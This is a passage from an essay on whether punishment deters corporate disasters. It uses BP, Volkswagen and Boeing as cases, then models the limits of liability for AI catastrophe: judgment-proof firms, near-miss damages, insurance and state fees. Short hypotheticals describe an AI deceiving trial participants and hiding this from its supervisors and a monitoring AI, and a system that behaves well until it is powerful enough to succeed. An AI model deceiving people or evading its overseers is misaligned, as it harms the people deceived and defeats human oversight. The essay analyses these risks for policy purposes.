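Thompson's last audit, in June 2020, found no new violations. That September he announced that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team*. Volkswagen said it had by then introduced or revised nearly 300 internal rules and expanded its whistleblower system. Thompson called the company a better organisation than three years earlier but said it would need "continued vigilance".

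This is the most encouraging report on any of the three companies, but it mostly concerns rules and procedures, which are easier to check than an engineer's willingness to refuse to write cheating software. The monitorship also excluded Porsche, which had sold some of the rigged diesels. Thompson's audits are public, but Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* explains that his reports under the criminal plea are not, so outsiders cannot check the fuller account.

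### Where fines did change behaviour

Three companies are too few to show whether punishment usually works. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) studies American fossil-fuel power plants from 2001 to 2020. It compares the change in emissions at plants that received a penalty of more than $5,000 for a first environmental violation with the change at plants within 60 miles of them that had no violations.

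| | Total emissions | Emissions per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | −36% | −11% (could be chance) |
| Sulphur dioxide | −45% | −15% |
| Nitrogen oxides | −27% | −5% |

The penalised plants switched to cleaner fuel and installed equipment to remove pollution. They also generated less electricity, which accounts for much of the fall in emissions. The comparison with neighbouring plants overstates the improvement if those plants raised their own emissions by generating more to replace that electricity, and understates it if they cleaned up because they feared being penalised next. The study therefore can't show whether a fine deters a company's peers.

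Foroughi and colleagues found that the companies' production costs rose by an average of $139 million after a violation, but their revenue rose by $161 million and their profits hardly changed. Higher electricity prices explain part of the extra revenue. A penalty can evidently change how a company behaves even when its customers pay much of the cost.

In a 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward measured how fining one mill affected others. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they had learned that the regulator was willing to fine them.

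Deterrence is easier at power plants and paper mills than at oil wells, because plants and mills pollute every day and regulators receive regular measurements of how much. A manager who cuts corners there can expect somebody to notice within months, whereas BP's managers could cut corners on many wells before one blew out.

### Rivals

Other oil companies seem to have responded more to the government than to what happened to BP. *Stock Markets Fail to Punish Firms that Cause Harm* (2022), a Regulatory Review article by the researchers who measured the damage to BP's brand, says the oil industry launched no major safety initiative after the spill. It contrasts this with the chemical industry, which started a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in India in 1984. The article suggests that oil companies did less because the spill had not hurt their own reputations.

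Other oil companies did take some precautions after BP's blowout. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion for equipment to cap a leaking deep-water well, and the industry's trade association set up a Center for Offshore Safety the next year. But the government had suspended their drilling, and from November 2010 it would not issue a deep-water permit unless a company could show that it could contain a blowout. The companies needed the equipment to resume drilling, and it helps only after a blowout has begun.

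Several other engine makers had emissions problems like Volkswagen's. American authorities accused Fiat Chrysler in 2017 of installing hidden emissions software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022. Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay about $2.2 billion over diesel vehicles it sold in the United States. Most of the design work on both companies' vehicles was done before Volkswagen was exposed in September 2015, so Volkswagen's punishment could not have influenced that work.

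Cummins, which makes engines for Ram pickup trucks, is a better test. In 2023 it agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, without admitting wrongdoing. The government said that about 630,000 of its engines from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices. If so, Cummins kept supplying them for several years after seeing what happened to Volkswagen. It may have believed its software was legal, or that nobody would find it.

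Airbus offers little evidence either way. Its comparable planes already used three sensors for the measurement that MCAS took from one, so it did not have the same fault to correct. Regulators changed more clearly. Europe's aviation authority examined the 737 MAX itself before letting it fly again, whereas before it had relied heavily on the FAA.

### The rules that followed

Governments rewrote their rules after all three disasters, and most of the main changes still stood in 2026.

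| Disaster | Change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | Separate agencies for leasing and safety (2011) | Reversed in July 2026 |
| Deepwater Horizon | Well-control rule (2016) | Largely in force after two revisions; a third proposed |
| Volkswagen | Road tests for new European cars (from 2017) | In force, with a stricter limit |
| Boeing 737 MAX | US law on aircraft certification (2020) | In force, with an exemption for two 737 MAX models |

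Before the spill, one American agency leased the seabed to oil companies and policed their safety. BP and Transocean had received 15 safety awards, and BP was a finalist for another from the agency in 2010. After the spill, the government split the agency in two so that the people selling leases would not also run inspections. In July 2026 the Interior Secretary signed an order merging the two halves again as the Marine Minerals Administration. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the earlier arrangement warned that this could weaken safety oversight.

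The rules for controlling wells have lasted better. In October 2010 regulators began requiring the kind of pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon's crew had misread. The main rule, issued in 2016, six years after the explosion, set stricter requirements for well design, monitoring and blowout preventers. The same month that rule was issued, the Chemical Safety Board complained that the reforms still did too little to make companies reduce risk themselves (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016)).

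The Trump administration loosened the well control rule in 2019, after reports that regulators had granted 1,700 waivers from it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). The Biden administration reversed some of those changes in 2023. The U.S. Department of the Interior said in *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* that the 2019 version had weakened certain safety provisions.

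In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed another revision (Federal Register, 2026). Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would submit less paperwork. The safety bureau, BSEE (2026), says the equipment requirements would not change. It estimates that the whole industry would save $434,412 over ten years, a tiny fraction of the cost of a single well. A separate proposal that August would ease safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

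European regulators made a more durable change. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments like the ones that exposed Volkswagen. The laboratory limit for a diesel is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the road test multiplies it by an allowance:

at first: 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

from 2020: 80 × 1.43 = 114 mg/km

from 2023: 80 × 1.1 = 88 mg/km

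The German motoring club ADAC found in 2019 that diesels approved under the road test emitted on average 76% less nitrogen oxide than the first Euro 6 cars. The scandal doesn't fully explain this improvement. European Commission researchers had reported in 2011 that diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and in May 2015, four months before Volkswagen confessed, governments had agreed to introduce a road test. Even in October 2015, the month after the confession, they chose a looser emissions allowance than the Commission had proposed.

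The aircraft law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, moves the flight controls without the pilot's command. It gives the FAA more say over which company employees certify planes on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with them. It also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's staff were confused about the company's safety procedures and that some doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

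The same law required a modern cockpit warning system in planes certified after December 2022. Boeing could not get the two remaining versions of the 737 MAX approved in time, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX planes, a power the agency had taken away in 2019.

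### Motive and information

Punishment gives companies a motive to take more care. Everyone also learns from a disaster what can go wrong, including companies that nobody will punish for it. Punishment and this new information usually come together, so it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

The trailers at Texas City help to separate the effect of punishment from the effect of the investigation's recommendations. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged the oil industry's trade association to keep such trailers away from dangerous units, and the association wrote a standard that bans lightweight wooden ones from hazardous areas. From 2013 a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, required blast-resistant trailers for contractors during major maintenance, although BP did not own it and its owners had paid none of BP's fines. The trailers may be one reason nobody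 died when that refinery exploded in 2018. The Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City had led to acceptable action. The exception would require companies to assess the safety effects of budget cuts and reorganisations.

Information can achieve very little if nobody has a motive to act on it, as Europe's four years of inaction on diesel emissions showed. Fear of punishment can supply that motive, but it can also make information harder to get. Transocean did not cooperate with the Chemical Safety Board after the spill, and the Justice Department had to sue to enforce the board's subpoenas. A company that expects lawsuits has good reason to keep its mistakes private, even if its rivals are making the same ones.

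Somebody also has to collect the information. The White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which costs $14 million a year, but Congress kept it open (Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*). OPB (2026) reported that in May 2026 the board was investigating a tank rupture that had killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and that a new budget proposal could end its funding before it finished.

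Motive and information help only if there is a next time. BP had other wells to drill more carefully, and Boeing had hundreds of planes to repair. After an AI catastrophe that permanently disempowered humanity, nobody could reform the company or learn from the investigation. The lessons would have to come before it, from near misses, meaning small harms that could easily have become catastrophes.

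Transocean had a near miss in December 2009 on its rig Sedco 711 in the North Sea, while working for a company other than BP. The crew were slow to notice oil and gas entering the well. Mud and gas reached the rig floor but did not catch fire, and the blowout preventer worked. Transocean wrote an advisory about what had gone wrong, but did not effectively pass it on to crews outside the North Sea before the Macondo well blew out in April 2010.

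## Why punishment fails when the loss is too large to pay

Punishment can reform a company only if the company gets a second chance. The threat of punishment can deter even a first disaster, but it has to work while the company is still deciding how careful to be. The strength of that threat depends on what the company expects to lose, which economists describe with a simple model.

### What a company weighs up

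The economist Gary Becker gave the model its basic form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. The size of the punishment, combined with the chance of receiving it, deters them. Boeing's fine looked weak by the same reasoning. Becker noted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government could save on police and courts by catching few of them and fining them heavily.

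Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, applied similar reasoning to accidents. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a company chooses the amount of care, x, that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The first x is what the care costs, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases. The chance that the company faces a lawsuit after causing harm is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. The term min(h, y) means the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company cannot pay more than it has. For a single precaution, the comparison becomes:

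expected saving = fall in the chance of harm × chance of liability × the smaller of harm and assets

The company takes the precaution if it expects to save more than the precaution costs. The benefit to society is the fall in the chance of harm multiplied by the whole harm, without the last two limits, because the loss is real whether or not anyone pays for it.

Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss. The company could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $1 billion a year.

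society's expected gain: 0.5% × $5 trillion = $25 billion

the company's expected saving: 0.5% × 100% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

Society would gain 25 times what the precaution costs, but the company would save only a quarter of what it spends, so it doesn't take the precaution. It makes this choice even though it has estimated the risk correctly and is certain a court would hold it responsible. If it thinks it has an even chance of hiding its part in the disaster, as Volkswagen hid its software for years, its expected saving halves to $0.125 billion.

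The $50 billion has to include everything the owners could lose, such as future profits and the value of the company's reputation. It therefore limits the combined penalties described in the earlier sections, because customers, lenders, regulators and courts can together destroy the company but cannot take more than it is worth. BP still had almost half of its value in late June 2010, so it could have lost more. In the imaginary case, no boycott or fine could make the owners bear the remaining $4.95 trillion of the loss.

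### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay the damages a court would order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident with a $100,000 liability. That person will take no more care than if the liability were $30,000.

According to Shavell, a company in this position may take too little care in what it does, and may also do things it should not do at all. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can never lose more than the $100 million. The imaginary AI company has the same problem. Suppose that running its system without the precaution earns it $2 billion a year. The expected loss to everyone else is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year, but the company counts only 1% of the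 $50 billion it could lose itself, or $0.5 billion, so it runs the system.

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it was careful. Under that rule, the $1 billion precaution pays for itself only if the company is worth at least $200 billion. A rule that punishes only carelessness gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat the precaution as proper care, taking it removes the whole 1% risk of losing the company instead of half of it. That is worth $0.5 billion to the imaginary company, which is still too little, but a company worth more than $100 billion would buy the precaution. The disadvantage is that victims have to prove carelessness, which *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies as a weakness of current American law.

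By these thresholds, the problem is much less severe for the richest companies. Several technology companies were worth more than $2 trillion in 2025. A company of that size would expect the precaution to save it $10 billion, so it would pay $1 billion for it but not $15 billion, even if the precaution were worth $25 billion to society. At the other extreme, Shavell shows that an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. A start-up that adapts someone else's powerful model may be able to do as much harm as the model's developer while having almost nothing to lose.

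A larger fine doesn't help once the company is already going to lose everything. If a harm costs $10 billion and the company has an even chance of escaping liability, a court can restore the incentive by awarding $20 billion, the kind of adjustment Becker had in mind. For the $5 trillion loss, the court could award $10 trillion and the company would still lose only the $50 billion it has. Becker acknowledged that when the harm exceeds what offenders own, fines alone are not enough, and courts also need prison or some other punishment.

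Prison could deter an executive whose company has too little money to pay. Shavell includes it among the remedies but notes that it is costly for society to impose. In the three disasters, however, courts sentenced nobody above the rank of department head to serve time. A prison term also can't last longer than the person's life.

The law sometimes caps a company's liability below the value of its assets. If the $75 million limit on damages for offshore oil spills had applied to BP, the company would have had the same incentives as if it had only $75 million to lose in damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), adds that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability would be unfair or bad for society.

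### Deaths, bankruptcy and the end of the courts

Courts routinely award damages for deaths, even though death is irreversible. Whether punishment can deter an irreversible harm depends on whether someone can still collect the damages.

| Irreversible loss | Example | Part of the formula that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths for which a company can pay | The Boeing crashes | None, if the victims can identify the company |
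| A loss larger than the company | A $5 trillion AI accident | Assets |
| An event that leaves no working court | Human extinction | Chance of liability |

In all three disasters, the company could afford to pay for the deaths it caused. Before the crashes, Boeing could expect to have to pay for any deaths, so it had a financial reason to prevent them. Volkswagen had almost no chance of being held liable for the premature deaths it caused, because nobody could identify the victims. The deaths were equally permanent in both cases, so permanence cannot explain why Volkswagen's incentive was weaker.

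Damages may still be too low. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, explains that American damages for a death leave out the value of the life to the person who died. Regulators value a life at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and court awards tend to be lower. A company that expects to pay $5 million for each death will take some care, but less than it should.

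A loss becomes too large to pay well before it threatens humanity. Weil says that current liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure of about $10 million each. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Courts and a government would survive such a disaster, and surviving victims could win their case, but most would collect almost nothing. A company would know this when deciding what precautions to take.

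Extinction would leave nobody to bring a case. Weil also includes disasters that people survive but that disrupt society so badly that the legal system stops working. Permanent disempowerment, the outcome in Carlsmith's argument, would also rule out liability, since people who have lost control of their governments cannot enforce a judgment. In all these cases the chance of liability is zero, so even a company worth $5 trillion would save nothing in damages by preventing the disaster.

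Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and points out that governments have it too. A government normally has a financial reason to prevent disasters, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims or let an essential industry collapse. If a $5 trillion accident bankrupted the company responsible, the government would end up paying part of the cost. An existential catastrophe would leave no public budget to protect, so this financial reason disappears, though officials would still have political and personal reasons to prevent one.

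In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) says that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Whether one agrees depends on how likely one thinks those catastrophes are. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion a year, which could easily exceed the cost of all the smaller accidents. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and ordinary lawsuits would cover nearly all the expected harm.

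### Identifying the company and reaching its money

The chance of liability can be low even when the courts work well. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, notes that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" interchangeably. It proposes distinguishing a company that escapes its victims from one that lacks the money to pay them. AI makes both problems worse.

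A victim has to show that the developer's conduct led to the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. If the victim does find out, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the criminal's actions. Courts may also take years or decades to decide, and the people who released the system may have left the company by then.

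Several companies often contribute to the same product. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is relatively easy to sue, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Many American states let a victim collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible. That helps when one of them is rich, but the victim still has to show that the rich company contributed to the harm.

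National borders limit the assets a court can reach. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few assets in their country. If the imaginary $50 billion company had only $2 billion there, and no other country's courts would help, the precaution would save it $10 million. American regulators could pressure Volkswagen because the company wanted to keep selling cars in the United States. They would have no such leverage over a foreign developer that gave its model away online and sold nothing to Americans. Strict liability in one country could also encourage developers to move to another.

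Governments are hard to sue even at home. Many are legally immune, and Weil doubts that the prospect of damages would influence officials much, since they respond more to politics than to losses of public money. Liability would therefore do little to restrain the leading AI companies if a government took them over. Tran adds that countries competing for an advantage in AI have less reason to agree on rules for compensating each other's victims.

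Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance. Two of them, a company's inability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit, weaken the case for relying on lawsuits.

### The threat before the event

Someone could object that this argument focuses too much on what happens after a catastrophe, because deterrence has to work before it. Weil made a related point in defence of liability when he told AXRP that juries need not calculate damages perfectly, as long as companies expect to pay for the risks they take.

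The objection is correct, and it explains why courts can deter deaths that they cannot undo. But a company also anticipates the limits of punishment. The $0.25 billion in the example is already an expectation, calculated before anything has gone wrong. A company that knows it can lose only $50 billion will plan for a loss of $50 billion, and if it knows that no court would survive, it will expect to pay no damages. The threat could still deter people who overestimate it, but it would be strange to rely on AI companies to do so when they employ many people who can calculate the expected loss.

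### Developers would die too

A better objection is that human extinction would kill the people who run AI companies too, so they have reason to fear it even without the threat of legal punishment. They also couldn't escape it through bankruptcy or a good legal defense, as they might escape a penalty.

How much this helps depends on the size of the risk. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At the regulators' $10 million a life, the comparison looks like this:

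expected profit: 50% × $100 billion = $50 billion

expected loss to 8 billion people: 1/1,000,000 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion

expected loss of the developer's own life: 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $10

Even without counting future generations, the gamble is bad for the world unless the system's users gain large benefits that aren't reflected in the profit. But the risk of death should barely affect the developer's decision. Even if a rich founder valued their own life at a hundred times the regulators' figure and also counted a family of five, the expected loss would be only a few thousand dollars.

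Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that many people put the chance of disaster far above one in a million, and often above 10%. At that level self-preservation should be a powerful motive, since few rich people would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying to become richer. But Filan conceded that such estimates may cover AI development as a whole. A developer deciding whether to delay one system or buy one precaution controls only part of that risk, which is why Carlsmith worried about small risks adding up across many developers.

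If the loss in the example were everyone's death instead of $5 trillion, the precaution would cut each person's yearly risk of dying by half a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $50,000 to each person. A founder who owned 10% of the company would bear $100 million of the precaution's cost, while an engineer with no shares would bear none directly. Self-preservation may therefore influence the staff more than the owners, although the owners usually make the decision.

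### Fear of smaller losses

Founders and investors can prevent a catastrophe without fearing one if their precautions against ordinary accidents also work against catastrophic ones. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also cuts the yearly chance of a smaller, $30 billion accident from 10% to 5%. That saves the company an expected $1.5 billion a year (5% of $30 billion). The company now buys the precaution for its own benefit, which also protects everyone else from the catastrophe at no cost to them.

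The strongest reason to think that ordinary punishment could reduce catastrophic risk is that some precautions against smaller harms also prevent larger ones. Better security against the theft of a model, for instance, could prevent both a costly crime and a much worse one. But a company can work on preventing small harms while neglecting catastrophic ones, as BP did when it concentrated on slips and falls instead of blowouts. Similarly, training a chatbot not to insult students is unlikely to fix a system that deceives its testers. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, but accepts that this won't work for dangers that give no warning.

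Fear of smaller losses can even make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a design change removes a 5% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident but adds a 1% chance of a $5 trillion one. The imaginary company's expected loss falls from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so it prefers the new design, even though society's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $50 billion. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company may be terrified of losing it, but will fear the $5 trillion accident no more than any other that would bankrupt the company.

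Investors who own shares in thousands of companies have more reason to want the company to spend the $1 billion, because a $5 trillion loss would damage the rest of their savings. But they would first have to learn about the danger, and Volkswagen's shareholders overlooked even published road tests. The investors would then have to persuade the people in charge, who may control most of the votes.

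### Managers who doubt the danger

The calculations so far assume that the company knows the true risk. Shavell extended the model to companies that don't, and found that underestimating the risk widens the gap between how much care they take and how much they should. If the managers of the imaginary company think the risk is a tenth of its true size, their expected saving falls from $0.25 billion to $0.025 billion.

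Making the company able to pay for everything would solve only part of the problem. If it had to pay the full $5 trillion, managers who thought the risk was a tenth of its true size would still expect the precaution to save $2.5 billion, and would buy it. If they thought the risk was a hundredth of its true size, they would expect to save only $0.25 billion and would refuse. Full liability can overcome much scepticism, but it cannot influence someone who is sure that the system is safe. Weil's example in 2024 was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not believe that AI threatened human survival.

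People learn to correct this kind of mistake when accidents are common, but nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* summarises a lecture by the law professor Jonathan Wiener, who argues that societies can learn from experience to deal with familiar problems such as overfishing, but that people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that fear of lawsuits may also discourage a company from investigating or recording a danger, because the records could later help victims prove that it was careless.

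Competition then favours the companies with the lowest estimates of the risk. If ten companies honestly assess equally dangerous systems, some will overestimate the risk and others will underestimate it, and those that underestimate it are the most likely to go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to be won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Even if the average company is right about the danger, the public is still exposed to the decisions of the most optimistic one.

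### A rival would do it anyway

Taking precautions is often worthwhile even if a competitor will build the same thing, though a manager who accepts that the danger is real may still think caution is pointless in that case. Suppose that two companies each run a system with a separate 1% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, which makes the total chance 1.99%. If one of them takes a precaution that halves its own risk, the total falls to about 1.5%. That reduction is almost as large as it would be if the other company did not exist.

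The argument works better when caution means losing the market. If a company delays its system by six months and a rival takes its customers with an equally dangerous system, the company loses a fortune and the world is no safer. A developer can also make its rivals less careful without releasing anything dangerous. Weil describes a leading company that publishes details of its methods, helping others catch up and pushing everyone to hurry. No court could sensibly make that company pay for a rival's accident.

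Liability gives a manager a reason for restraint even when they expect a rival to take the same risk. If the resulting disaster is one a company can pay for, a court charges the company that caused it, so the manager gains by holding back and leaving the rival to pay the damages. Self-preservation does not provide the same reason, because extinction would kill the managers of both companies. A manager who is convinced that the rival will take the risk anyway cannot reduce their own chance of dying by holding back, and may as well take the profits in the meantime.

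## Ways to charge for the risk before a catastrophe

A court cannot collect $5 trillion from a company worth $50 billion, but lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make the company pay some money before a catastrophe, while it is still solvent. Under some proposals, the company would pay after a small accident exposes the danger. Under others, it would pay for running the risk at all, through an insurance premium, a government fee or a fine for unsafe conduct.

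### Damages for near misses

An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that no company or insurer could pay compensation for it and no court could enforce payment. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging for such risks when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for. If the accident could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe.

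Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

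compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

punitive damages: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. That is far more than they lost, because the company would be paying for the danger it created for everyone else.

The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if some accident of this kind was bound to happen. A company with an even chance of avoiding one would expect to pay half as much. To make up for this, the court has to divide by the chance of a near miss:

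award = expected loss that no court could collect ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose the imaginary $50 billion company had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the $5 trillion loss, instead of 1%. Its victims could take the $50 billion but would go without the other $4.95 trillion. The expected loss they could not recover is therefore 0.1% of $4.95 trillion, or $4.95 billion a year.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Could the company pay? |
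|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9.9 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $49.5 billion | Barely |
| 5% | $99 billion | No |
| 1% | $495 billion | No |

At 10%, the incentive is about right. If a $1 billion precaution halved the chances of both the near miss and the catastrophe, the company would save an expected $2.5 billion a year, about as much as society would.

Below about 10%, the award is more than the company owns. The uncollectable loss is 99 times the company's value, so the company can pay the award only if near misses are at least 99 times as likely as the catastrophe. For a company worth $2 trillion, they would need to be only one and a half times as likely. For human extinction, even the $2 trillion company could pay the right award only if near misses were 40,000 times as likely, because 8 billion deaths at the regulators' $10 million a life come to $80,000 trillion.

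An award that is too small can still deter a company a great deal. If there were a 5% chance of a near miss each year, and each one cost the company its entire $50 billion value, it would expect to lose $2.5 billion a year. Its expected loss from the catastrophe alone would be only $0.05 billion a year.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a relative of this scheme in 2023, called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but would make developers pay extra for any harm that resembles it:

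damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm, and lawmakers choose M and F. N is how many of eight listed warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, careless monitoring by the owner and theft of other people's property. If M is $1 million and F is 3, a $10 million harm with no warning signs costs the developer $11 million, and the same harm with four signs costs $891 million. Under Hanson's formula, the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But lawmakers would have to estimate it when they chose F, before they had seen any accident, while Weil's jury would at least know how one system had failed.

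### Rare warnings and hidden ones

Weil concedes that near-miss damages work badly if near misses are unlikely, because developers and their insurers could then be confident of never paying and would take too much risk. Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely. Their likelihood depends on how AI systems fail. A system that misbehaves carelessly will probably cause many small accidents before a catastrophe, but the kind Carlsmith worries about, which behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed, may cause none.

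Companies could also make near misses rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the imaginary company trains away the small deceptions that victims notice but leaves the underlying tendency, and so the chance of a catastrophe, unchanged. The chance of a near miss falls from 10% to 5%, which saves the company an expected $2.5 billion a year. A court that understood this would double the award, but the company couldn't pay it.

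Weil acknowledges this danger too, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This condition is sensible, but a jury would need to know which precautions do both. It also doesn't stop a company from quickly paying victims for their silence, so the scheme needs a duty to report accidents as well.

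American law is another obstacle. Juries can normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. State courts and legislatures could drop that requirement, but they cannot remove the limits the Supreme Court derives from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Weil's calculation requires $2 billion, which is 200 times the $10 million compensation. At nine times, the jury could award $90 million, less than 5% of that amount.

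In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would have harmed would be outside the lawsuit. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the company's scheme could have done much more harm if it had worked. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was the one suing. A state could instead collect a fine, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

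### Compulsory insurance

Weil also wants legislatures to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would start paying premiums when it released a system, before any accident. If no insurer would sell it an affordable policy, it could release the system only by persuading investors to set aside enough money to cover potential claims.

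Requiring insurance partly solves the problem of managers who don't believe in the danger, because they would have to convince an insurer that stands to lose money if the managers are wrong. However, the winner's curse affects insurers too, because the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the cheapest policy.

The size of the policy matters more. Weil puts the upper limit of current liability insurance at around $10 billion. If a $5 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the expected payout from a $10 billion policy is only $10 million. The insurer has the same judgment-proof problem as the company, because it can't lose more than the policy promises. It therefore has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $5 trillion. It would expect most claims to come from ordinary accidents and would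 probably inspect for those.

The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, together had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024. A law that required $5 trillion of cover would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the system. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should debate the law as a ban.

Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and some have been wary of much smaller AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies.

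Insurance could in principle make near-miss damages work better by turning a rare and ruinous award into a regular bill. If a company had a 10% chance each year of facing a $49.5 billion award, its premium would be at least $4.95 billion a year. But the insurer would need $49.5 billion to pay the award, and California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Legislators would also have to change that rule.

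### A government fee

A government can promise more than any insurer, because it can tax and borrow. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes that every developer should have to buy indemnification from the state, a promise that the government will pay for a catastrophe the developer causes. The price would depend on how dangerous the developer's systems are:

yearly fee = chance of catastrophe × loss that nobody could collect

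The imaginary company would pay $4.95 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save it about $2.5 billion in fees, so spending $1 billion on the precaution would be worthwhile. Unlike near-miss damages, the fee doesn't depend on small accidents happening. It would still deter if the catastrophe left no government to pay the victims, because the company would pay the fee before any catastrophe happened.

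An honestly calculated fee for the risk of extinction would amount to a ban even if the risk were small. At a one-in-a-million chance per year, the fee would be $80 billion a year, more than the hypothetical company is worth.

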